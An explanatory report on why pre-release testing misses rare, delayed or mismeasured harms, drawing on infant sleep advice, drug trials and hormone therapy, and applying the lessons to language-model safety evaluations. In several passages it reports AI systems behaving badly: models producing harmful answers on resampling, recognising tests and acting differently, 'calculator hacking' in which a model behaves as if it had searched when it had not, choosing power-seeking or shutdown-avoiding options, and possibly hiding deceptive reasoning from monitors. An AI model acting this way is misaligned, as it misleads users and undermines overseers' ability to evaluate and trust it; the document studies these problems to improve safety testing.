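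To find out when the danger could have been recognised, Gilbert and colleagues collected 40 studies that compared babies who had died with living ones. They added the studies in order of publication, recalculating the combined result each time. By 1970, after only two studies, the odds of SIDS were 2.93 times as high for babies sleeping on their fronts as for those on their backs (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 7.47). Because SIDS is rare, the risk was also nearly three times as high. But nobody had combined the two studies. Researchers published nothing more on the question until 1986, although several had collected data in the meantime, and the first overview of the evidence did not appear until 1988.

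Whether the evidence in 1970 was strong enough to change the advice is debatable. The lower end of the interval was not far above 1, and the lead researcher on one of the two studies doubted his own results because they depended on how he recorded the babies' position. When Gilbert and colleagues compared sleeping on the front with all other positions combined, the difference was not statistically significant until 1986. They argue that the early results should have prompted more research, even if the evidence was too weak to change the advice. That is hard to dispute, because the advice reached millions of parents and had never been based on a study that tested it.

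The statistics on infant deaths were also misleading. SIDS became an official cause of death in the UK only in 1971, so when the numbers rose, many experts thought doctors were just relabelling deaths they would once have blamed on respiratory disease. Researchers did not publish clear evidence of a real increase until the 1990s. By then several countries had begun telling parents not to put babies to sleep on their fronts, and SIDS rates fell by 50 to 70%.

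Gilbert and colleagues used this fall in deaths to estimate how many babies died because of the delay. They assumed that, with better advice, the rate in England and Wales would have been 0.6 deaths per 1,000 births all along, as it was in the year after the government's campaign began. On that assumption, the delay led to about 11,000 more deaths between 1974 and 1991, or nearly 12 a week. They estimated that there were 50,000 or more such deaths in the United States, the rest of Europe and Australasia. They call the estimate for England and Wales crude, and it attributes the entire fall to sleeping position. An earlier review would have prevented all these deaths only if the authorities and parents had acted on it quickly, but preventing even a small fraction of them would have saved thousands of babies.

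### How careful parents hid the danger

The studies of sleeping position had comparison groups, but the groups were not random because parents decided how their babies slept. Parents who followed medical advice tended to have babies at lower risk for other reasons, which Gilbert and colleagues call the "healthy adopter" effect.

An invented example shows how differences between families can completely hide the harm done by bad advice. Suppose that front sleeping triples any baby's risk of SIDS. Among babies who sleep on their backs, 1 in 1,000 die in low-risk families and 3 in 1,000 die in high-risk families. Official advice recommends front sleeping, and only the low-risk families follow it. Their babies' risk rises to 3 in 1,000, the same as that of the high-risk babies on their backs. A researcher who compared the two positions would find no difference in death rates, even though the advice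 had tripled the rate among the families who followed it.

If the advice changes and the same families follow it again, the low-risk babies will sleep on their backs, and 1 in 1,000 of them will die. If the high-risk babies now sleep on their fronts, 9 in 1,000 of them will die. The researcher would now think that front sleeping multiplies the risk by nine.

The real figures moved in the same direction, with the combined odds ratio for front against back sleeping rising from 2.95 in studies from before the advice changed to 6.91 in later studies. Gilbert and colleagues mention other possible reasons for the rise, including bias in how bereaved parents reported whichever position was considered harmful. They also found that the odds ratio was lower in studies where more of the living babies slept on their fronts, which fits the healthy adopter explanation. The danger of front sleeping was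 large enough to be visible anyway, but a smaller one might have been hidden completely.

Parents had little chance of noticing the danger, because almost every baby who slept on its front survived. Babies also tend to sleep longer in that position, which seemed to confirm the advice. But the longer sleep may have been a sign of the danger. Gilbert and colleagues think it probably happens because lying on the front makes it harder for a baby to wake and weakens its control of breathing and circulation.

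### Satisfaction, changing behaviour and context

People's satisfaction with a programme mostly reflects how it felt to them. It carries some information about benefit, since people will usually notice if a counsellor is cruel or a course is a waste of time. But to know whether the programme helped, they would have to compare how they fared with how they would have fared without it, which they cannot do. Staff are still tempted to treat satisfaction as a sign of benefit because they can measure it at once. Developers run into the same problem when they take users' approval of a chatbot update as proof that the update is good for users.

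People also change their behaviour in response to a programme. For example, a boy who gets a counsellor may come to expect support that disappears when the programme ends. McCord tested this explanation for her results and found some evidence for it. Staff adapt too, and their choices about whom to help or send to camp become part of the programme.

For these reasons, a good result in one place may not hold elsewhere, or even in the same place on a larger scale. One example comes from northern Bangladesh, where poor families often go hungry in the months before the rice harvest because there is little farm work. In a randomised trial in 2008, economists offered households a small subsidy, enough for a bus ticket and some food. Many more households then sent someone to look for work in another area, and their families ate better as a result. The charity Evidence Action turned the idea into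 No Lean Season, a large programme that offered small loans for the journey.

Evidence Action already had this favourable evidence, but it had the expanded programme tested in another randomised trial in 2017. This time, offering the loans did not measurably increase migration or income. One suspected reason is that field workers made many of the loans to families in which someone would have migrated anyway. The charity published the result, stopped raising money for the programme and closed it in 2019. Problems with a local partner also contributed to the closure.

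The trial did not show that No Lean Season had hurt anyone, only that it had failed to help. But an ineffective programme can be as hard to recognise as a harmful one. Borrowers who travelled and came home with wages would have looked like successes to the staff, just as the teenagers who stayed out of prison did to the documentary's makers.

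## Why does testing before release miss serious flaws?

Even a careful test, like the first trial behind No Lean Season, can miss a flaw because it covers too few cases, ends too soon, involves people or conditions unlike those after release, or measures the wrong thing. More testing of the same kind helps only if the original test covered too few cases.

### Too few cases

Suppose a surgeon has performed an operation 100 times without a disastrous complication. The true complication rate may be zero, or the 100 patients may have been lucky. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember a simple rule from the statistician Hanley for working out how high the rate could be.

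If every case has the same independent chance p of going wrong, the chance that all n cases go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a test finds no failures in n cases, the rule of three puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate at 3/n. After 100 operations without a failure, the limit is 3%, close to the exact figure of 2.95%. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the rule for samples larger than 30. The true rate may be far below the limit. The rule assumes that a tester would recognise a single failure. That is reasonable for a very rare malformation, but an elderly patient could have had a heart attack without the drug, so the tester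 needs a comparison group.

Drug regulators have a standard for how many patients a company should study. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline that Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on, covers drugs for long-term use against conditions that are not life-threatening. The rule of three shows what a perfectly clean result would mean at each of its recommended sizes:

| Patients who take the drug | Length of treatment | Highest plausible rate of a harm that nobody suffered |
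|---|---|---|
| About 1,500 in total | Any, including short-term use | 1 in 500 |
| 300 to 600 | 6 months | 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 |
| 100 | 1 year | 3 in 100 |

ICH gives the same 3% figure for the one-year group. It does not expect trials to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. If a drug seriously injures 1 in 1,000, there is a 22% chance that none of the 1,500 patients will be injured. If it injures 1 in 10,000, that chance is 86%, yet the drug would injure about 100 people if a million took it.

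The gap between testing and use is much wider for AI systems. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test queries on a chatbot and sees no failures. The failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures a day if the chatbot received a billion daily queries. To show with the same confidence that it fails at most once a day, the developer would need three billion test queries without a failure, equal to three days of traffic. These volumes are realistic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports that people send language models billions of queries a day.

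Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may comply the next time. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five fairly small models that their developers had trained to be safe. When Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and if it wrongly flagged just one harmless answer in 10,000, most requests would appear to have produced a harmful answer even if none had.

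Generating ten thousand answers to every request is impractical for routine testing, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled answers from this unsafe version, and corrected for the alteration. If a harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version as from the original, it counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute-force sampling, and its estimates matched. But each estimate applies to one exact wording of a request, and innocent rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

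### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

If a developer can't test enough queries to see a rare failure, it may still be possible to estimate how close the tested queries came to one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a paper mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, proposed a method with four steps:

1. For each test query, find the elicitation probability, which is the chance that an answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that produced a harmless answer in the test may still have an elicitation probability of 1%.
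2. Convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line here.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the result back into a probability.

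Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the riskiest 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 reaches 1%. Between those two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the straight line continues, −ln p falls by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. The forecast is therefore about 5% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries and about 13% for the riskiest of 100,000. The developer would learn that some users will probably meet a query that often produces harm, although no query in the test did so even 2% of the time.

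To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances, meant to extract instructions for making them. They used small samples of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in much larger samples. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% over a wider range of sample sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts were very far off.

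Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence of instructions, because the researchers could calculate it without sampling any answers. But a model could word the same instructions in many other ways. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

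The method assumes that later queries will be the same mix of requests as the test queries, only more numerous. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the mix changes, and they note that attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new uses for it. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. They expect longer extrapolations to work, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would span six orders of magnitude.

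A follow-up found large errors even when the mix of messages was the same in testing and later use. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used toxic messages from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, to forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one case, chosen because the error was large, they randomly split the messages into 250 for the test and 2,050 for the later use, and the forecast was about 60 times too low.

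If one prompt in 100 million makes a model comply with a dangerous request, a million test prompts will probably include none, while ten billion real prompts will include about 100. Developers can try to forecast such rare failures by extending a straight line through the highest test scores, but Schwarzer and Niekum explain how the forecast can be wrong. The highest scores may not follow a straight line, or the test may lack a rare kind of query that turns up later, so the line describes only the ordinary queries. Real messages are probably more varied than queries written by one model, which may be why the method did worse on them than in the original experiments.

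One proposed remedy is to train the model itself until the forecast is accurate. In two artificial settings, this cut the forecast's average squared error by factors of 14 and 60. For a small model on the toxic messages, the improvement was typically only about threefold. So far, forecasting reduces the number of test cases a developer needs, but it depends heavily on the test including the kinds of query that cause the worst failures.

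### Too short a time

ICH asks for only 100 patients to take a drug for a full year because most side effects first appear within a few months, though it acknowledges that some serious ones may appear only after more than six months. A test cannot find a harm that takes longer to appear than the test lasts, however many people take part. A trial of DES in a million pregnant women that ended when their babies were born would have found none of the daughters' cancers.

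Adding up the time that different patients spend on a drug is misleading. If 1,200 patients take it for a month, the total is 100 years of treatment, the same as for 100 patients who take it for a year. The larger group is better for finding a rare rash in the first week, but it can't reveal damage that begins in the tenth month of treatment.

Longer trials would find more slow-developing harms, but they would also delay useful drugs for people who need them. Under the 1995 guideline, companies can usually apply for approval with six months of data, and Europe allowed them to submit the one-year data after approval. Few people would accept a twenty-year trial of every new medicine, so finding harms that take decades to appear is mostly left to monitoring after release.

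Tests of language models can be much shorter. The methods of Angell and Jones both score individual answers, which works for finding dangerous instructions. But the harm from the fictional email tool built up over years of correspondence, so a billion drafts might all have passed if graded separately.

### The wrong people or conditions

The rule of three applies only to people or queries like those in the test. Drug trials often exclude the patients who are most likely to come to harm. Writing in 2015 for the James Lind Library, a website on the history of fair tests in medicine, the British cardiologist John Hampton complained that trial patients tended to have only the disease under study, while his own patients always seemed to be older and to have several. Thalidomide is an extreme case, because more tests on adults who were not pregnant would have made it look safer without revealing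 the danger to a fetus.

The measured failure rate of a language model depends on the queries used to test it. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often random strings of text made twelve models produce extremely long answers, and how often they made ten of those models fall into repetition. They estimated small probabilities by splitting them into steps. For example, if one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those produces a very long answer, the probability of a very long answer is 1 in 100. At each step, the method searches near the prompts that have already produced the longest answers, so a few hundred queries can be enough. But the results varied widely with the set of prompts, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating them as rates in real use. Even an exact failure rate is of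 little help to a developer if the test queries don't resemble the ones users send.

A developer with a model already in use can test the next one on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The researchers argue that ordinary safety tests cover too narrow a range of uses and rely on deliberately difficult prompts, and that models sometimes recognise them as tests and behave differently. They instead take a random sample of past conversations, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply, and another model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers repeat the check on real traffic to see whether the test correctly predicted the model's behaviour.

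When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the researchers could compare the two methods, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts. The simulation did less well against the simple assumption that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, it gave a better estimate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and it was not more accurate overall. This is partly because many of the rates hardly changed, and a developer can't know in advance which ones will.

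One forecast badly underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the true rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the system that produced the test replies and the one that served real users. A larger sample of conversations would not have corrected that problem, but a more faithful copy of the live system might have.

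The simulation also left out business customers, software that connects directly to the model, and conversations with attached files. It generates only the next reply, so it may miss how a user and a new model adapt to each other. Old conversations also can't include uses that people will discover only after the new model is available. Even a simulation of one million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million.

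### The wrong measure: heart drugs that raised deaths

People who have survived a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Survivors with many extra beats were known to have about four times the risk of death, and in the 1980s drugs became available that suppressed the beats very well. Many doctors used the number of extra beats as a proxy for the risk of death, so they concluded that the drugs would save lives and began to prescribe two of them, encainide and flecainide. *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, by DeMets and Friedman, describes how a trial that counted deaths proved this reasoning wrong.

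There had already been a warning in 1980, when Hampton and his colleagues gave a similar drug, lorcainide, to patients who had just had a heart attack. It reduced serious heart rhythm disturbances, but 9 of the 48 patients who took it died, compared with 1 of 47 on a placebo. If the drug had no effect on deaths, a result at least this unfavourable to it would occur in about 1 in 120 trials. Hampton's team attributed the difference to chance because they had designed the trial to measure heart rhythms and the total number of deaths was about what they had expected. Several journals rejected the paper, and it was not published until 1993.

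The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran a pilot study of 500 patients to see whether drugs could suppress the extra beats safely. The results were encouraging, but the study was too small to show any effect on deaths, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. The institute therefore began a full trial of encainide, flecainide and moricizine in June 1987 and planned to enroll 4,400 patients.

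The trial's design favored the drugs. Patients first tried them openly, and only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% went on to the main comparison. The trial excluded patients who could not tolerate the drugs or whose rhythm got worse. By the end of March 1989, the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 75% of the 2,309 patients who had started this first stage, according to the investigators' *Preliminary report* (1989). The trial then randomly assigned each of these patients to continue with the drug that had worked or switch to a placebo.

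The original plan was to test only whether the drugs reduced sudden deaths. The independent board monitoring the trial added a threshold for harm before it saw any results. In September 1988 it learned of 19 sudden deaths among 571 patients in one group and 3 among 576 in the other. The board had chosen not to know which group was taking the drugs, and it thought there were too few deaths to justify a recommendation. The group with 19 deaths was the one taking the drugs. Reports that arrived late later narrowed the gap to 22 deaths against 10.

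The difference kept growing, and in April 1989 the board recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. Patients had been followed for an average of ten months. The final report on the two drugs, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives these figures:

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
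| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

DeMets and Friedman label the same totals as deaths and cardiac arrests, and their breakdown includes seven patients on the drugs and one on a placebo whom doctors resuscitated. Excluding these eight patients, 56 died on the drugs and 25 on a placebo. By either count, the drugs more than doubled the risk of death in patients whose extra beats they had suppressed.

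Less serious events did not reveal the danger, because patients in the two groups were about equally likely to faint, develop heart failure or have another heart attack. The investigators could not explain how the drugs killed people. Hampton thinks the most likely reason is that such drugs can cause dangerous rhythms as well as suppress harmless-looking ones. Extra beats may also be a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death, in which case suppressing them would not remove the underlying danger.

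The moricizine trial continued in a new form, with a placebo group from the first day. The investigators could now compare deaths during the first two weeks, when the earlier patients had all been taking a drug. In those weeks, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on a placebo, and the trial ended in 1991. The old design would have missed this difference because patients who died in the first two weeks never reached the main comparison.

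A larger trial measuring only heart rhythms would have shown more precisely that the drugs suppressed extra beats, making doctors more confident in a lethal treatment. Fewer than 1,500 patients were enough to reveal the harm once researchers counted deaths. ICH asks for larger safety studies when the evidence of benefit comes from a proxy, but the extra patients help only if researchers also record the outcomes that matter.

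Evaluations of AI models have the same weakness. Some use the probability that a model will produce one fixed sentence as a proxy for whether it will reveal dangerous information, and a benchmark with errors in its answer key can mark correct work as wrong. Williams and colleagues often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and they warn that future models may reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions. A developer could then check a billion conversations and find less deception than before only because the models had become better at hiding it.

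## Why does harm stay hidden after release?

Harm can stay hidden after release, even when many people are injured, because somebody still has to connect the injuries with the product. An injury that strikes one in 10,000 users may not appear in a small test, but it will happen about a thousand times once ten million people use the product. Those users will also include the old, the sick and others whom trials leave out. Connecting an injury with the product is hard when the injury is common anyway, appears years later, or strikes people who differ from non-users in other ways.

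### Common harms and the background rate

A heart attack caused by a drug looks like any other heart attack. The only sign of the drug's effect is that its users have more heart attacks than they would have had without it. Investigators have to find these extra cases on top of the background rate, which is how often the harm occurs without the product.

Suppose n people use a product, and a fraction b of them would have had a heart attack this year anyway. The expected number of heart attacks is nb, but chance makes the actual number vary, with a standard deviation of about √(nb). If the product multiplies the risk by RR, the relative risk, it adds nb(RR − 1) heart attacks. A cautious investigator might want the extra cases to amount to three standard deviations before blaming the product:

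nb(RR − 1) = 3√(nb)

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 9 / (b(RR − 1)²)

If the background rate is 1% and the product raises the risk by 5%, n is 360,000. That many people would have about 3,600 heart attacks anyway, give or take 60, and the product adds 180. The table shows how quickly the number of users grows as the effect gets smaller, with the background rate still at 1%:

| Relative risk | Users needed for a signal | Extra cases among 100 million users |
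|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 1,000,000 |
| 1.2 | 22,500 | 200,000 |
| 1.05 | 360,000 | 50,000 |
| 1.01 | 9 million | 10,000 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they apply only when the investigator knows the background rate exactly. An investigator who has to estimate it from a comparison group of the same size needs about twice as many people in each group, because chance affects both counts. With exactly that many, the observed difference will still fall short of three standard deviations about half the time.

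More users reduce the effect of chance, but they do not correct a wrong background rate. If 1% of these people would have had a heart attack anyway, but the investigator believes the figure is 1.05%, a 5% increase in risk would go undetected even with a billion users.

A rare and distinctive injury is much easier to detect. Suppose a malformation normally occurs in one birth in a million, and a drug causes it in one birth in 1,000. The formula doesn't work here because it relies on a bell-curve approximation, which requires a reasonably large expected number of background cases. It gives an n of about nine, but nine births would probably not include a single case. For rare injuries, it is better to calculate how likely a cluster would be by chance. Among 10,000 exposed births, the drug would cause about ten cases. Without the drug, the expected number would be 0.01, and the probability of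 three or more would be about one in six million.

This is why a handful of cases was enough to expose thalidomide and the cancer risk of DES. The heart attacks in the earlier example affect one user in 2,000, half the rate of these malformations, yet detecting them takes hundreds of thousands of users.

### How growth multiplies a late harm

If a harm takes L years to appear and the number of people exposed doubles every d years, that number grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) before the first users fall ill. With yearly doubling and a latency of five years, the factor is 32, so a product that had reached 10,000 people when its first users were exposed will have reached 320,000 when they fall ill. If recognising the harm takes another two years, the total will be 1.28 million. Free software can spread faster. An app that doubles its users every three months will grow 16-fold during a one-year latency.

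Growth also dilutes the evidence. Suppose the product doubles the risk of a disease after five years of use and has no effect before then. When the first cohort falls ill, only one user in 32 has used the product for five years, so the relative risk averaged over all users is only about 1.03. With a background rate of 1%, an investigator who studies all users together would need more than 900,000 of them to detect the effect. An investigator who studies only the five-year users would need 900, which the product would have once it had reached about 29,000 people. But that requires a record of when each person started.

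### Hormone replacement therapy

Hormone replacement therapy involved all of these difficulties. The ovaries produce less oestrogen after menopause, and many women take oestrogen to relieve hot flushes and other symptoms. Women who have a uterus usually also take a progestin, because oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the womb lining. In the 1990s more than one in four American women took oestrogen, with or without a progestin, according to OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025). Many hoped the therapy would also protect them from heart disease and dementia.

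A lot of evidence supported that hope. A ten-year study of 48,470 postmenopausal American nurses found that those who had never taken oestrogen were nearly twice as likely to develop major coronary heart disease, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Estrogen Found to Reduce Risk of Heart Disease*. Other studies of women who had chosen for themselves whether to take hormones suggested that users had a 40 to 50% lower risk. Hormones also improved cholesterol levels, and experiments on monkeys suggested that they protected the heart.

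Some researchers were sceptical. Rossouw warned in *Debate* that studies of hormone users had systematic biases that exaggerated the benefits and understated the risks. A randomised trial in women who already had heart disease had found no overall benefit and an apparent rise in heart problems during the first year. But many researchers thought any early danger might be limited to women with existing heart disease.

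The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a large American research programme, tested the treatment by randomly assigning 16,608 mostly healthy women aged 50 to 79 to a daily pill of oestrogen and progestin or to a placebo. The trial was supposed to last eight and a half years, but in May 2002 its monitoring board recommended stopping it after an average of 5.2 years. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues, 2002) reported the results below. A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, so 1.29 means a rate 29% higher with the hormones.

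| Outcome | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | Change per 10,000 women per year |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 1.29 (1.02 to 1.63) | 7 more |
| Stroke | 1.41 (1.07 to 1.85) | 8 more |
| Blood clot in the lungs | 2.13 (1.39 to 3.25) | 8 more |
| Invasive breast cancer | 1.26 (1.00 to 1.59) | 8 more |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.63 (0.43 to 0.92) | 6 fewer |
| Hip fracture | 0.66 (0.45 to 0.98) | 5 fewer |

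The investigators also counted the main diseases and deaths from other causes together. Each year 170 of every 10,000 women on hormones had one of these events, compared with 151 on the placebo. A doctor with 100 such patients on hormones would expect one or two events a year anyway, and could not notice one extra event about every five years. But if a million women took the pill, it would cause about 1,900 extra events a year.

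Even this trial was barely large enough for heart disease. Women on the placebo developed it at a rate of 30 per 10,000 a year. By the formula, detecting a relative risk of 1.29 requires about 36,000 years of treatment if the background rate is known, or about 71,000 in each group if it has to be estimated. The hormone group provided about 44,000. The lower end of the confidence interval was therefore very close to 1, and when Rossouw and colleagues adjusted for repeated checks of the data, the interval widened to a range of 0.85 to 1.97. The adjusted interval for breast cancer also included 1, but the statistical test the board had chosen in advance for that disease had clearly passed its limit for stopping the trial.

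Cholesterol was a misleading proxy for heart disease risk. Compared with the placebo, the hormones lowered "bad" LDL cholesterol by 12.7% and raised "good" HDL cholesterol by 7.3% in a sample of the women, but the hormone group as a whole had more heart disease.

The increase in breast cancer took years to appear. In the first two years, 37 women on hormones and 47 on the placebo developed the disease, so a two-year trial might have suggested that the pill was protective. In the fourth and fifth years, the numbers were 74 and 34. Rossouw and colleagues caution that the figures for single years are small, but the late rise fits earlier studies in which the risk was higher after more than five years of use.

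### Why the earlier studies had looked so good

The healthy adopter effect is an obvious explanation, as in the infant sleep studies, because the women who took hormones may have been wealthier or more careful about their health.

Another flaw, unrelated to how healthy the users were, was that the studies started with women who were already taking hormones, as the epidemiology article *Point* explains. In the randomised trials, the danger to the heart was greatest soon after women started taking hormones. Most women in the earlier studies had already passed through that period, so the researchers never counted the heart attacks that occurred during it.

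Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalyzed the nurses' data to see whether a better analysis would have found the danger. They treated the data as a sequence of imitation trials. In each one, they compared eligible women who started hormones with eligible women who didn't, and followed both groups from that point, whether or not the women kept to their choice. For those who started, the hazard ratio for heart disease was 1.42 in the first two years and 0.96 over the whole period. The apparently large benefit had disappeared, but the confidence intervals were wide (0.92 to 2.20 for the first two years), so the nurses' data alone would not have proved harm.

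Hernán and colleagues concluded that most of the disagreement with the WHI could come from differences in how long the women were followed and how long after menopause they started treatment. Prentice (2008), in *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research*, likewise found that the two kinds of study agreed on an early rise in heart disease and a later rise in breast cancer. If they are right, the earlier researchers had enough information to doubt the benefit but analysed it in a way that hid the early harm.

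### A second look at age

Prescriptions fell sharply after 2002 among women of all ages, OPB reports, and the FDA put its most serious warning on all oestrogen drugs. But the women in the WHI trial were 63 on average, more than ten years past the usual age of menopause. Researchers began to suspect that hormones are safer for the heart in women who start soon after menopause, an idea they call the timing hypothesis.

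Later analyses of the trial gave it some support. *The Tissue Selective Estrogen Complex* reports a hazard ratio for heart disease of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.54 to 1.43) among women who started the combined pill less than ten years after menopause. Among those who started at least twenty years after menopause, it was 1.66 (1.14 to 2.41). The evidence for this trend was borderline, and the trend did not appear when researchers grouped the women by age. The result for women who started within ten years is also compatible with either a large benefit or a substantial harm. On the index of all the main diseases, the combined pill still caused 12 extra events a year per 10,000 women in their fifties, compared with 38 among women in their seventies.

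In November 2025 the FDA began removing the warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from menopause hormone therapy. HHS, the US health department, announced that the new labels would recommend starting within ten years of menopause or before age 60. It attributed the old warnings to a "statistically non-significant" rise in breast cancer and suggested that hormones might cut the risk of cardiovascular disease by up to half, a figure close to that from the studies of the 1990s. Experts quoted in Scientific American's *FDA Strips Health Risk Warnings from Menopause Hormone Therapy* agreed that the old warnings had overstated the risks, but cautioned that the announcement exaggerated the benefits.

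Researchers are still comparing women who choose hormones with women who don't. Infobae's *La terapia hormonal para la menopausia podría tener beneficios para la salud* (2026) reported on a study of more than 2,700 American women with hot flushes or night sweats, in which those who took hormones had a 22% lower risk of heart disease and stroke. The researchers warned against using the finding to justify taking hormones to prevent heart disease.

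A much larger Danish study shows how much such comparisons depend on statistical adjustment. It followed 876,805 women from their 45th birthday. Each year, about 54.9 of every 10,000 women who had taken hormones died, compared with 35.5 of every 10,000 who had not, according to HealthDay's *Menopausal Hormone Therapy Not Linked to Increased Mortality Risk* (2026). Much of this gap probably reflects age, because women tend to start hormones some years after 45. After adjustment, the hormone users' death rate was 4% lower than the others', with a confidence interval of 2 to 7% lower. The interval is narrow because the study was huge, but it accounts only for chance, not for errors in the adjustment. Because the adjustment turned a rate 55% higher into one 4% lower, a small error in it could easily hide a real harm or create a false benefit.

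The WHI trial is still the best evidence that the combined hormone pill does not protect older women's hearts and probably harms them. Its effect on the hearts of women who start early is still uncertain. The warnings may have harmed women in their fifties by discouraging them from taking it for severe symptoms, a use the trial was not designed to test.

### Why so few injuries get reported

Doctors who suspect that a drug has injured a patient can report it to the manufacturer or the authorities, but most do not. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review, collected 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the side effects were missing from it. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, so one report could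 represent between about six and fifty cases.

Serious injuries often go unreported too. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median share of cases that went unreported was 85%. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which large areas of skin peel away, is hard to overlook. Yet only 4% of 674 episodes in Canada over six years reached the national monitoring programme, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. Those roughly 27 reports may still be enough to arouse suspicion because the condition is so rare.

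These percentages probably understate the problem for common illnesses. Researchers can count a side effect as unreported only if they recognise it as a side effect. If a woman on hormones had a heart attack in 1995, her doctor had little reason to suspect a pill that was supposed to protect her heart. Neither her doctor nor a researcher searching the hospital's records would have counted the heart attack as a side effect.

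A low reporting rate also weakens the statistics. Suppose doctors report 6% of all heart attacks among a drug's users, whatever the cause. An investigator who relies on these reports would need six million users instead of 360,000 to detect a 5% increase in risk over a background rate of 1%. The investigator would also need to know the reporting rate precisely. If a news story prompted doctors to report 7% instead of 6%, reports would rise by about 17%, more than three times the increase caused by the drug.

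Reports of adverse drug reactions in the European Union's database have increased, but the increase seems to come mainly from patients and other members of the public reporting less serious reactions after a 2012 change in the law, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*. The extent of under-reporting is still unknown and may differ from one drug to another. A drug with twice as many reports as its competitor may therefore be more dangerous, more widely used, or more familiar to the doctors who report reactions.

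## Was the danger unknown, or known and not acted on?

Few doctors suspected that hormone pills could harm the heart. With asbestos and leaded petrol, people publicly warned of the danger early on, yet the harm continued for decades. Writers on AI safety disagree about which kind of case is more typical.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) stresses that severe flaws often take years to discover. Its examples include lead, asbestos, tobacco, CFCs and thalidomide, all of which people once thought were safe. It also cites KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go and is normally far stronger than any amateur. Researchers found a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently. The paper therefore recommends releasing new technologies slowly, so that flaws can appear before they affect many people.

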